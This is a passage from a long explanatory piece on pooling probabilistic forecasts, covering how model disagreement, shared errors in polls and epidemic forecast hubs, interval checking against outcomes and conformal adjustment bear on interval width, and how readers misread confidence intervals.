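Disagreement can justify a narrower interval when forecasters disagree because they know different things, since the average of their forecasts contains some of what each of them knows. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of three independent quantities and some noise. Each of three forecasters sees a different one of these quantities and correctly treats the other two as unknown. Their own variances average 3.5. The expected squared error of their average forecast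 is only 2.83, but the linear pool's variance averages 4.17.

*Every pooling rule has its world* describes a similar effect for probabilities. If two people start from even odds and independent evidence brings each of them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, their odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. A linear pool would stay at 80%.

The proof also shows that Lahiri and colleagues add disagreement to the squared error of the pooled mean, while the linear pool adds it to the models' average own variance. In the example with standard deviations of 4, Lahiri and colleagues' sum is 8.2 + 7.8 = 16, which equals the average own variance. The linear pool adds the 7.8 to that 16 and so counts disagreement twice. If the models' variances are unbiased, the linear pool's variance is therefore also too large as a measure of the uncertainty of a randomly drawn forecaster.

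The remaining choice is between 16 and 8.2. A variance of 16 is right for a planner who picks one model at random and relies on it. For a planner who uses the pooled mean and wants an interval that contains admissions 95% of the time, 8.2 is right because it is the expected squared error of her forecast.

### Does more disagreement mean larger errors?

The proof concerns averages over many forecasts, so disagreement could still be useful if the pooled mean made larger errors in weeks when the models were further apart. Knüppel and Krüger show that there is no such link when the forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, the models are unbiased, and the weights minimise the error of the pooled mean. Disagreement then only adds noise to the width of the interval.

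With other weights, disagreement can predict the size of the error. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to an excellent model and a poor one. When they disagree strongly, the poor model pulls the average far from the excellent model's forecast, so the error tends to be large. The planner would still gain more by changing the weights than by using disagreement to predict errors.

Krüger combined two forecasts of US inflation, the average from a survey of professional forecasters and the forecast from a statistical model. In forecasts for the current quarter, disagreement made up 7% of the pool's uncertainty on average. It rose to 47% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020, when the survey participants knew about the financial crisis and the pandemic but the statistical model had only older data. The survey was more accurate both times. Someone who knew that the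 forecasts differed because of this gap in information would have given the survey more weight instead of widening the interval around the average.

### When the models are overconfident

The proof does not apply if the models' own variances are too small. The original ten models each have a standard deviation of 2, so their average variance is 4, while their disagreement is 7.8. If those variances were unbiased and such values were typical, the expected squared error of the pooled mean would be 4 − 7.8 = −3.8, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative.

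This lets the planner test the models for overconfidence without knowing any outcomes. The models' average squared error can never be smaller than their disagreement, whatever the outcome. If the average of the models' own variances stays below their disagreement over many weeks, the models are overconfident as a group. A single week is weak evidence, because even well-calibrated models will sometimes be unusually far apart. Passing the test doesn't show that the models are well calibrated, since models that agree closely can also be overconfident.

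In this situation the extra width of the linear pool may be an advantage. Its variance of 11.8 is right if the squared error of the pooled mean averages 11.8. The identity implies that the models' squared errors would then average 11.8 + 7.8 = 19.6, almost five times their stated variance. The linear pool is too wide if the models are less overconfident than that, and too narrow if they are more overconfident. Quantile averaging, with a variance of 4, is right only if the squared error of the pooled mean averages 4.

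In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove a more general result using the probability that each past forecast gave to values no higher than the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly, like the ranks in a rank histogram, and their variance is 1/12. The variance is smaller if the forecast distributions are too wide and larger if they are too narrow.

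The linear pool's probability is the weighted average of the models' probabilities, and an average cannot vary more than its most variable component. Suppose two models are calibrated, so that each one's probabilities have a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between them is 0.5. With equal weights, the pool's variance is three-quarters of 1/12, or 1/16, so the pool is too wide. If the models are too narrow, and their probabilities have a variance of 1/9 and the same correlation, the pool's variance is three-quarters of 1/9, or 1/12, which matches that of a calibrated model.

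Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool has worked well in practice, where the component forecasts are often too narrow. But the pool corrects their width exactly only by chance. If all the models' forecasts are already too wide, a linear pool may not be able to correct them, whatever the weights.

### What a model's own variance includes

The case for adding disagreement therefore depends on how the models arrive at their own variances. A variance based on a modelling team's past forecast errors already reflects the times when the central forecast was wrong, so adding disagreement counts the same errors twice. Knüppel and Krüger consider unbiased variances especially plausible for statistical models, because fitting such a model is implicitly meant to produce them.

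A simulation model's variance may instead include only the random variation that would occur if the model's assumptions were correct. It then leaves out any error from wrong assumptions, and disagreement between models is one of the few indications of how large that error might be.

The exchangeable view of climate models leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that the true average level of admissions is as far from the centre of the models as a typical model is, and that ordinary weekly variation adds a variance of 4. The error of the pooled mean then has variance 4 + 8.67 + 0.87 = 13.5. The linear pool's variance of 11.8 is fairly close but too small, because the pool treats the ten models as the whole range of possibilities. In this case the planner should add the disagreement between the models and allow for having only ten of them.

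### Centring and trimming

When the variances are roughly unbiased, the *centred linear pool* can be used to remove the models' disagreement from the pooled variance. Knüppel and Krüger shift each model's distribution so that its mean equals the pooled mean, then average the probabilities as usual. The pooled variance is then the average of the models' own variances.

For the ten hospital models, which all have the same standard deviation, the centred pool is identical to the quantile average. For the two normal distributions with means of 100 and 120, its standard deviation is 7.9, compared with 7.5 for the quantile average and 12.7 for the linear pool. If the models' variances are unbiased, the centred pool is still too wide, but its variance is too large by only the expected disagreement, which is half the linear pool's excess.

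They tested it on forecasts of US inflation from 1976 to 2018, combining two models with equal weights. One quarter ahead, they found no significant difference between the linear pool and the centred pool. From two to five quarters ahead, the centred pool scored significantly better in seven of eight comparisons, though the improvements were small. The test somewhat favoured narrower intervals, because both models' variances already exceeded their average squared errors.

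A *spread-adjusted* pool multiplies the models' own standard deviations by a factor estimated from past data but leaves their disagreement unchanged. This can turn the pooled distribution into a row of narrow peaks around the models' forecasts. In the example with standard deviations of 4, reducing the pool's variance to 8.2 would mean shrinking the models' own standard deviations to about 0.6. Centring the models first avoids this, because their standard deviations then only have to shrink to 2.9. For inflation two to five quarters ahead, the centred and spread-adjusted pool had the best score in most of Knüppel and Krüger's comparisons.

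*Trimming* removes some forecasts before averaging. Exterior trimming removes the outermost ones, which narrows the pool, and interior trimming removes central ones, which widens it. The results for the ten models with standard deviations of 2 are as follows.

| **Linear pool** | **Disagreement** | **95% interval** |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 7.8 | 8.3 to 21.7 |
| Without the lowest and highest | 3.5 | 9.7 to 20.3 |
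| Without the two at 15 | 9.75 | 8.1 to 21.9 |

Forecasters can remove whole models, as here, or remove the highest and lowest probabilities separately at each value. The second method may drop different models at different values, so it usually keeps some information from more models. Taking the median is the most extreme form of exterior trimming, and it gives the same combined distribution whether applied to the probabilities or to the values.

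Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually fast rate of spread to their outbreak simulation. For the highest number of cases in one week, the trimmed linear pool scored better than the untrimmed one for 69% of outcomes. But a planner should have a reason to think an outlying model is wrong before removing it, because if only one hospital model includes norovirus, exterior trimming may remove that model's warning.

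### What has worked in practice

Neither quantile averaging nor the linear pool is more accurate on all real data. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) reviews results from several fields. Quantile averaging did better for surveys of professional economic forecasters, results for electricity prices were mixed, and the two methods were about equally accurate for wave heights. Roger Cooke and others found the linear pool noticeably more accurate in collections of expert judgements from many subjects, and they warn that quantile averaging understates uncertainty.

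Even the direction of the error varies. *CALQA* (2026) cites work that found averaged quantiles overconfident, but also an analysis of M4, a large forecasting competition, in which intervals with averaged endpoints were mostly too wide. Wu and Griffin pooled 32 models for each of nine exchange rates and found the linear pool close to calibrated for most of them. Their pool of four models for US inflation failed the main calibration tests whichever way they weighted past performance.

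In epidemic forecasting, the best way to pool models appears to depend on the time horizon. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that a simple linear pool tends to give intervals that are too wide for short-term outbreak forecasts. For longer-term projections of COVID-19, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best.

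A pooled forecast that is too wide can still be worth using. In Krüger's simulation of three forecasters who each see one quantity, the best single forecaster had an average CRPS of 1.05, where lower is better. The linear pool scored 0.96 and quantile averaging scored 0.95. Both were underconfident, but the gain from a more accurate mean was much larger than the difference between the two methods. A forecaster who could see all three quantities would have scored 0.68, so sharing the underlying information would have helped far more than combining the forecasts by either method.

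Taylor and Meng propose a compromise called *angular averaging*. On a graph of the models' cumulative probabilities, the linear pool averages points along vertical lines, and quantile averaging along horizontal ones. Angular averaging uses sloping lines, at an angle chosen for its score on past data. It gives the same mean as the other two methods. Its variance is lower than the linear pool's and, under certain assumptions, higher than quantile averaging's.

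Someone who needs only the width of the interval can ask how much of the disagreement to add:

variance for the interval = average own variance + λ × disagreement

The linear pool sets λ to 1. The centred pool sets it to 0, as does quantile averaging for normal models with equal standard deviations. If the models' variances are unbiased, the right value is −1. The planner can estimate λ from past weeks by subtracting the average own variance from the average squared error of the pooled mean and dividing by the average disagreement. If, over 50 weeks, the squared error averaged 9, the own variance 4 and the disagreement 7.8, λ would be (9 − 4)/7.8 = 0.64. Fifty weeks give only a rough estimate, and one standard error either side of it spans about 0.4 to 0.9.

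Adjusting λ cannot help much when the models' forecasts are close together but wrong. Krüger's two inflation forecasts for a year ahead were close even in late 2008 and the spring of 2020, when the two forecasts for the current quarter were far apart. Most of the uncertainty a year ahead came from future shocks, which neither forecast could take into account.

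## Errors all the models share, and checking intervals against outcomes

Suppose someone adds 500 patients to each of the ten hospital forecasts. In hundreds of patients, the forecasts now run from 15 to 25, and the pooled mean rises from 15 to 20. The models disagree exactly as much as before, so every interval moves up by 5 and keeps its width. The interval for the pooled mean becomes 17.9 to 22.1, the interval for an eleventh model 13.0 to 27.0, and the linear pool's interval 13.3 to 26.7. If 1,500 patients then come, the pooled mean is 500 patients too high, and the planner could not have detected this error by comparing the forecasts with one another.

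### What averaging removes

Each model's error has a part that all the models share, c, and a part particular to that model, eᵢ. With Y for the outcome:

mᵢ − Y = c + eᵢ

Averaging leaves c as it is, while the particular parts partly cancel. If those parts are independent of one another and of c, and average zero over many models, then for n models:

expected squared error of the pooled mean = mean square of c + (variance of eᵢ) / n

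The difference between two models' forecasts is mᵢ − mⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ. The shared error cancels, so disagreement between the models measures only the errors specific to each one.

The shared part of the error includes mistakes all the models make, such as leaving out norovirus, and events no model could have predicted, such as an unusual number of accidents. Lahiri and colleagues split economists' forecast errors in much the same way. Estimating the size of the shared part requires outcomes as well as forecasts.

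Suppose the squared error of the hospital planner's pooled mean averaged 9 over 50 past weeks. The variance between models is 8.67, so with ten models, errors specific to each model contribute 0.87 and error shared by all of them contributes about 8.1. If ordinary weekly variation has a variance of 4, the other 4.1 comes from mistakes the models have in common, which are typically about 200 patients in size. Using a hundred models instead of ten would reduce the average squared error only from 9.0 to 8.2.

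Changing the weights doesn't remove the shared error either. Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* that if every model is too low, so is any weighted average of them.

### How much error election polls share

Elections are good for measuring shared error because many organisations poll the same race and the result is known soon afterwards. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The errors below are in percentage points of the Republican share of the two-party vote, so an error of one point is an error of two points in the lead.

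| **Office** | **Typical error (root mean square)** | **Expected from random sampling** | **95% intervals that contained the result** | **Average size of the shared error** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |

The typical error across all the races was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margins of error imply. Those margins usually cover only chance variation in who was sampled.

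In the model used to estimate the shared error, every poll of a race is off by a common amount, which may drift over time, plus its own random variation. When the model was tested on artificial polls with no shared error, the average estimate of that error was about 0.2 points. The 2.1 points estimated for Senate races is far more than the method would produce if there were no shared error.

For Senate races, the mean squared error is 3.7², or 13.7. If the shared errors are roughly normal, their average size of 2.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 and a variance of 6.9, about half the mean squared error. The typical error of an average of polls would then be as follows.

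| **Number of polls averaged** | **If all the error were independent** | **With the shared part** |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues think that pollsters share errors because they have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. A surprise in turnout then affects all their polls. It can also affect several races. Within a state, the shared errors for two offices had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50.

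Doubling every margin of error would be a poor general remedy, because the error that polls share does not shrink as samples grow. A huge but unrepresentative online poll has a tiny stated margin, which would still be tiny when doubled. When a reader made this point in a blog discussion, *Survey Statistics* (2026), Andrew Gelman, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary and not a rule. In the same discussion, a researcher described an extension of the analysis to 6,375 polls of 318 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, which showed a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors. More uniform errors, even if smaller, would make the spread of the polls a worse guide to how far off the average may be.

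National polls shared an error in the 2024 presidential election. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2025) examined 60 of them from the final two weeks. Their average absolute error on the margin between the candidates was 2.6 points, and their average signed error was 2.5 points in the Democrats' favour. The two figures can be that close only if nearly all the polls erred in the same direction. If 60 polls of 1,000 people each differed from the result only through sampling error, a 95% interval for their average margin would be about ±0.8 points.

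The polls also agreed with one another unusually closely. AAPOR attributes this to more pollsters adjusting their samples using party allegiance and past votes, which probably reduced the spread. It found no evidence for some observers' suspicion that pollsters had adjusted their results to match competitors.

In the November 2026 midterms, the error went the other way. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the final polling average for the House had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points, and that they were on course to win by roughly 13. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. In the races examined in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026), Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points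 on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. They did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the direction of each miss were a separate coin toss, a split that lopsided would happen about 0.4% of the time.

Morris mainly blames the models of who would vote, not a failure to reach Democrats. In that pollster's surveys, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Rothschild suggests that pollsters' corrections for earlier misses may have contributed to the new one.

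A forecast of several races together is especially sensitive to shared error. Democrats won all six Senate races that a leading forecaster had rated as toss-ups. If the races were independent coin tosses, one party would win all six only 3% of the time, but an error common to all six makes a sweep much more likely. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys in those races and found that every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. The pollsters' average errors still ranged from 2.1 to 7.2 points, so the errors specific to each pollster were also large.

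### Checking intervals against past outcomes

Because disagreement reveals nothing about shared error, a forecaster has to compare past intervals with what happened.

1. Collect past pooled forecasts made at the same horizon, with the intervals exactly as they stood at the time. A record of one-week forecasts says little about four-week forecasts.
2. Decide which version of the outcome counts. Hospitals report some admissions late, so the first published figure for a week may be too low.
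3. Count how often the 50% intervals and the 95% intervals contained the outcome.
4. Compute the interval score for each case and average it.
5. Note whether each miss was above or below the interval, and whether misses came in runs.

Coverage alone is easy to get right with useless forecasts. Someone who reports zero to a billion patients in 19 weeks out of 20, and an absurdly narrow range in the other week, will have 95% coverage. The *interval score* prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u with a stated level of 1 − α:

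interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if it lies outside)

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score, compared with 4 for a 50% interval.

Take the two 95% intervals from the previous section, for models with a standard deviation of 2, and suppose that 2,000 patients come. The interval from quantile averaging, 11.1 to 18.9, misses by 1.1:

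7.8 + 40 × 1.1 = 51.8

The linear pool's interval, 8.3 to 21.7, contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 13.4. In a week with 1,800 patients, both intervals would contain the outcome, and quantile averaging would have the better score, 7.8 against 13.4. One miss of this size adds a penalty equal to the linear pool's extra width summed over about eight weeks.

Evaluators of epidemic forecasts usually report the *weighted interval score*, which combines the scores of several intervals and the error of the median. Weeks with many patients tend to produce large scores, so two methods are comparable only when scored on the same set of forecast targets.

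The direction of the misses is informative even when there are few of them. If misses above and below are equally likely and independent, six misses will all fall on one side only 3% of the time. A forecaster who finds such a run should look for a shared bias before widening the interval, since moving the centre might correct the error with less extra width. But moving the centre helps only if the misses keep the same direction. Polls understated Republicans in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, but taking 2.5 points off the Democrats' lead in 2026 for that reason would have increased the miss from about 4 points to about 6.6.

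### How many past cases are enough

On average, a 95% interval should miss one case in 20, and an interval with true coverage of 85% misses three. The difference is hard to see in a short record. Assuming independent cases, the table gives a number of misses at which a forecaster would reject the claim of 95% coverage, and how often that rule gives the right answer.

| **Past cases** | **Misses needed to reject 95%** | **Chance of rejecting when coverage is 95%** | **Chance of rejecting when coverage is 85%** |
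|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 1.6% | 35% |
| 50 | 6 or more | 3.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2.8% | 94% |

About 50 independent cases are therefore enough to detect the difference most of the time, but 20 usually are not. If a normal forecast is just narrow enough to reduce the coverage of its 95% intervals to 85%, its 50% intervals will contain about 38% of outcomes, and detecting that shortfall takes about 100 cases.

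Forecasts from one epidemic provide fewer independent tests of the intervals than there are forecasts, because their errors are often related. If a new variant spreads faster than the models assume, the forecasts will probably be too low in many cities for several weeks in a row. Four-week forecasts issued in consecutive weeks also cover mostly the same weeks, so one surprise can make several of them wrong.

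The formula for correlated models also applies to correlated misses. If misses within an epidemic have a correlation of 0.1, then 50 weeks from a single epidemic provide about as much information as 8 independent cases. Ten weeks from each of five epidemics provide about as much as 26. Economists have the same problem. Forty years of quarterly forecasts for the United States make 160 cases, but the country had only four recessions between 1986 and 2025. Excellent coverage in a record taken entirely from quiet years may not indicate how well the intervals will perform in the next crisis.

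### What the forecast hubs found

Since the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists have built large records of pooled forecasts through *hubs*, which collect forecasts from many teams in a common format and combine them. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020 and published forecasts one to four weeks ahead. How often its intervals contained the outcome depended heavily on the phase of the epidemic. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that 95% intervals for weekly cases contained fewer than half of the outcomes while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Averaging coverage over the whole pandemic would hide this, and hospitals most need a reliable upper limit when cases are growing.

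In each round of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under four scenarios, such as high or low vaccine uptake. The hub combined these projections in a linear pool that excluded the highest and lowest values. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the 14 published rounds with what happened.

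| **Outcome** | **95% intervals of the median individual model** | **95% intervals of the combined projection** |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40% | 79% |
| Hospital admissions | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

The models were badly overconfident, and adding their disagreement repaired much of the damage but not all of it.

These figures leave out some of the largest shared errors. Howerton and colleagues wanted to test the models and not the scenarios, so they counted only the scenarios closest to reality and dropped the weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant. That removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. On average, such variants arrived 22 weeks into a projection. Anyone who read the intervals as forecasts of what would happen, whichever scenario came true, would have faced the excluded errors too. Even when the scenarios allowed for the Delta variant's speed of transmission, the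 combined projection missed the timing and size of its wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during an early-summer lull.

Coverage can depend heavily on how the forecasts are combined. Shandross and colleagues combined 42 models' forecasts of US influenza admissions, made one to four weeks ahead over two seasons, in several ways. The 95% intervals from a linear pool contained 96.0% of outcomes, compared with 81.1% for the median of the models' values at each probability and 77.9% for the mean of those values. The methods used the same forecasts, so the gap of 18 percentage points between the linear pool and the mean came entirely from how each treats disagreement among the models.

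The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the median method for its official influenza ensemble. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) report the ensemble's coverage for three seasons in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*.

| **Season** | **National, 50% intervals** | **National, 95% intervals** | **States and territories, 50% intervals** | **States and territories, 95% intervals** |
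|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

The intervals look better in the later seasons, but three epidemics are too few to conclude that they have improved. The national figures for 2022–23 come from 14 weeks of forecasts at four horizons. In 2024–25 the 50% intervals were too wide and the 95% intervals slightly too narrow, so multiplying all the widths by one number could not have corrected both.

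Frutos and colleagues also tried weighting the models by their scores over the previous two, four or six weeks. Each season, at least one of these weighted ensembles beat the official one, but no single version did so consistently. The models with the best recent scores often did not score best next. In 2022–23, a weighted mean based on six weeks of scores did 3.6 times worse than the official ensemble for national admissions.

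In England, 90% intervals for respiratory illnesses often contained close to 90% of outcomes in winter 2024–25. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that coverage for influenza was usually higher, but fell in mid-November, when admissions started to rise earlier than expected.

### Bands from past errors

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can build an interval from the pooled mean's past errors instead of using the models' own intervals. These errors include the error all the models share, the errors specific to each model and the outcome's own variability, in the right proportions as long as the next error comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

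In the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, for example, national polls had average errors in the margin of −3.3, 1.4, −0.1, −3.0, 1.0, 3.7 and 2.5 points, according to AAPOR.

1. Square the errors and average them. The result is 6.1.
2. Take the square root, 2.5 points, as the typical error.
3. Multiply by 2.36, the t multiplier for seven errors measured from zero. The 95% band is ±5.8 points.

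Around the 2026 House average of 8.9, this band runs from 3.1 to 14.7, which contains the result using either Rothschild's figure of 13 points or Morris's 14. It is about seven times as wide as the ±0.8 expected from sampling error alone with 60 polls. But seven presidential elections are a small and imperfect record for a midterm, so one success is weak evidence that the band is reliable.

The Federal Reserve publishes its economic projections with a range of one typical error on either side of the central projection. Reifschneider and Tulip's figures for the typical error cover the past 20 years, with a separate figure for each variable and horizon. The range should contain the outcome about 70% of the time if errors are roughly normally distributed and no larger than in the past.

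The choice of window matters because a 20-year record that begins in 2010 includes the pandemic but not the financial crisis of 2008. Since November 2007, the Federal Reserve has partly allowed for changing conditions by asking its policymakers to judge whether current uncertainty is greater than, smaller than or similar to the historical level.

Reifschneider and Tulip averaged the errors of individual forecasters, so a band built their way around a pooled mean would usually be too wide. It is better to build the band from the pooled mean's own past errors, if they are available.

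### Conformal adjustment

*Conformal adjustment* keeps the models' intervals and widens or narrows them by an amount taken from past cases. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. For a 95% interval it works as follows.

1. For each past case, measure how far the outcome lay beyond the nearer end of the interval. If it lay inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
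2. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Take the number whose rank is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of the new interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

Suppose the hospital planner has intervals from quantile averaging for 39 past weeks. The rank is 0.95 × 40 = 38, which is the second-highest of the 39 numbers. If the outcome in that week lay 2.6 beyond that week's interval, this week's interval widens by 2.6 at each end, from 11.1–18.9 to 8.5–21.5.

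The reasoning is the same as for the eleventh model's rank among ten forecasts. If the new week is exchangeable with the 39 past weeks, its number is equally likely to take any of 40 ranks, and the wider interval contains the outcome in 38 of them. That gives 95% coverage for any distribution, even if all the models are biased in the same direction. With fewer than 19 past cases, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, so the method can't produce a finite 95% interval.

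The 95% is again an average, here over repeated records of 39 weeks. About one such record in twenty would give an interval whose real coverage is below 88%. The method also doesn't move the interval's centre. If all the misses were above the interval, widening both ends would waste half of the extra width, and the planner would do better to adjust each end separately.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an epidemic. If 35 of the 39 weeks come from summer and the new one is in December, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Some versions respond to drift by widening the interval after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each hit. Their long-run coverage is close to 95% even when conditions change, but the misses may still cluster at the start of each wave.

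Amaral and colleagues tested a related repair on eight models that estimated recent COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany, where late reports made the latest figures too low. The most common fault was intervals that were too narrow. For each probability level, they multiplied the distance between the model's value and the number of admissions already reported by a factor, φ:

new value = admissions already reported + φ × (old value − admissions already reported)

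They chose the φ that would have scored best over roughly the previous three months. This improved the scores and coverage of almost every model. It can also correct a shared bias, since a φ above 1 at every level moves the whole forecast up. Weighting the models by past performance also improved coverage, but scores improved modestly at best and often got worse.

Both repairs assume that future errors will resemble past ones. From the polling record before 2026, a forecaster could have expected an error of that size but could not have known its direction. A hub's record before Omicron contained no wave as fast as Omicron's. A forecaster can test how much this matters by leaving out each past epidemic or recession in turn, building the band from the others, and checking how often it contains the outcomes in the one left out.

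### When there is no record

Some forecasts concern an event that will happen only once or is decades away, so there are no past intervals to check against outcomes. The best substitute is usually the record of similar forecasts. For example, nobody can measure the error that polls of a race share until the votes are counted, so Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest using the average shared error from earlier races in its place. The forecaster has to judge how similar the earlier cases are, and should name them so that others can object.

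Parts of a long forecast may also be checkable sooner. Someone who predicts a technology's progress over 30 years can use the same method to give intervals for each of the next two years, then check those against the outcomes. Poor coverage at two years is a clear warning about the longer forecast, but good coverage doesn't establish that the 30-year intervals are sound, because slow errors shared by all the models have had little time to build up.

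An analyst can test experts who give forecasts by asking them other questions. In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, experts give ranges for quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts whose ranges are accurate and informative get more weight on the real question. Colonna, Nane and colleagues applied the same test to 22 COVID-19 models in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (2022) and found that good central forecasts did not guarantee good ranges. The test cannot reveal an error that all the experts share only on the real question.

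If none of this is possible, the planner can add an allowance for shared error. Suppose she has no record and thinks the ten hospital models could easily all be wrong by 300 patients in the same direction. Working in hundreds of patients, adding 3² = 9 to the linear pool's variance of 11.8 gives 20.8, and a normal 95% interval would run from 6.1 to 23.9. The 9 is a guess, but leaving it out assumes there is no shared error. The polls give some idea of how large shared error can be, since in Senate races it was about as large as all other error combined.

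She can also work backwards from the decision. The hospitals have room for 2,000 patients, so they would run out of beds only if the pooled mean of 1,500 were 500 too low. She can then ask what could make all ten models wrong by that much, and whether a norovirus outbreak would be enough.

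## What readers take a reported interval to mean

The hospital planner reports a pooled forecast of 1,500 patients with a 95% interval of 1,290 to 1,710. She knows that the interval is for the average of many models, but a manager deciding how many nurses to call in could easily take it as a range for the number of patients. If he also assumes a normal distribution, he will put the chance of more than 2,000 patients at less than one in 100,000, whereas the linear pool put it at 7.6%.

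Most experiments on this mistake have used the results of scientific studies rather than forecasts. Readers had to distinguish between how precisely an average was measured and how much individual outcomes vary around it.

### A boulder-sliding game

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, asked people to imagine a contest in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, versus 100 for the standard one. Slide distances for each boulder have a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time. Renting it is worth 7% of the prize, or 17.5 Ice Dollars, to a player who cares only about expected winnings.

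The 2,351 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw one of two charts based on the same 1,000 simulated slides of each boulder. One chart showed 95% confidence intervals for each boulder's average slide, which extended about a metre either side of the average, so the bars for the two boulders were well apart. The other showed 95% prediction intervals for a single slide, which extended 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely. Some captions described only the kind of interval shown, and others described both kinds.

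The results below are averages for the 1,743 participants who correctly answered that the standard boulder would win half the time.

| | **Chart with confidence intervals** | **Chart with prediction intervals** | **Correct answer** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price offered, caption matching the chart | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Price offered, caption describing both intervals | 72 | 54 | 17.5 |
| Estimated chance of winning, caption matching the chart | 86% | 67% | 57% |

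The group shown confidence intervals overestimated the chance of winning by 29 percentage points, and the group shown prediction intervals overestimated it by 10. The fuller caption narrowed the difference in price from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. If hospital managers behave in the same way, a note explaining that admissions vary more than the average will only partly correct their misreading of a chart that shows the interval for the average.

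A second experiment added two charts and recruited 2,400 new participants, of whom 1,830 passed the same check. One chart kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of single slides. The other animated one random slide of each boulder at a time, so viewers could see how often the special boulder won. The average price was 88 Ice Dollars with the ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation.

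Half the participants in this experiment saw a special boulder that averaged 116 metres and won 76% of the time. Those who saw prediction intervals or the animation estimated this chance about correctly, while both groups that saw confidence intervals still overestimated it. Among people who saw ordinary confidence intervals, the average estimate was only 3 points higher for the stronger boulder than for the weaker one, although the true chance was 19 points higher. Many of those who saw the weaker boulder answered close to 100%, which left little room for a higher estimate with the stronger one.

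Participants also placed 100 balls in bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end. Every group got the averages about right. For the weaker boulder, the standard deviation of the slides they expected was about 11 metres in the groups shown confidence intervals and 17.5 in the other two. Someone who took the confidence interval as the range of slides would have given a standard deviation of about half a metre. So the readers shown confidence intervals allowed, on average, for a good deal of variation that the chart didn't show, but not for enough.

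The prediction intervals had an advantage here because all the questions were about single slides. If the questions had been about an average effect, a chart of prediction intervals could have misled readers in the opposite direction. Hofman and colleagues did not test this, but they cite an earlier experiment in which lay readers greatly overestimated how much a sample average would vary.

Marking the average on a chart may add to the problem by drawing attention away from the spread. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four types of display, including intervals and animations, with and without the means marked. Adding the means slightly biased people's estimates of an effect and their decisions. In the boulder game, the choice of interval made a far larger difference.

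### Economists reading regression results

*Econometrics and decision making* (Soyer and Hogarth, 2010), a working paper later published as *The illusion of predictability* (2012), tested whether experts, who calculate standard errors themselves, do better. The 257 academic economists in the study read the results of a regression, a method that fits a line relating one quantity to another.

In the example, a person chooses an amount X of some costly activity and receives a payoff Y. Each extra unit of X raises the payoff by 1.001 on average. This slope is estimated precisely from 1,000 observations, with a standard error of 0.033, but individual payoffs vary around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 29.

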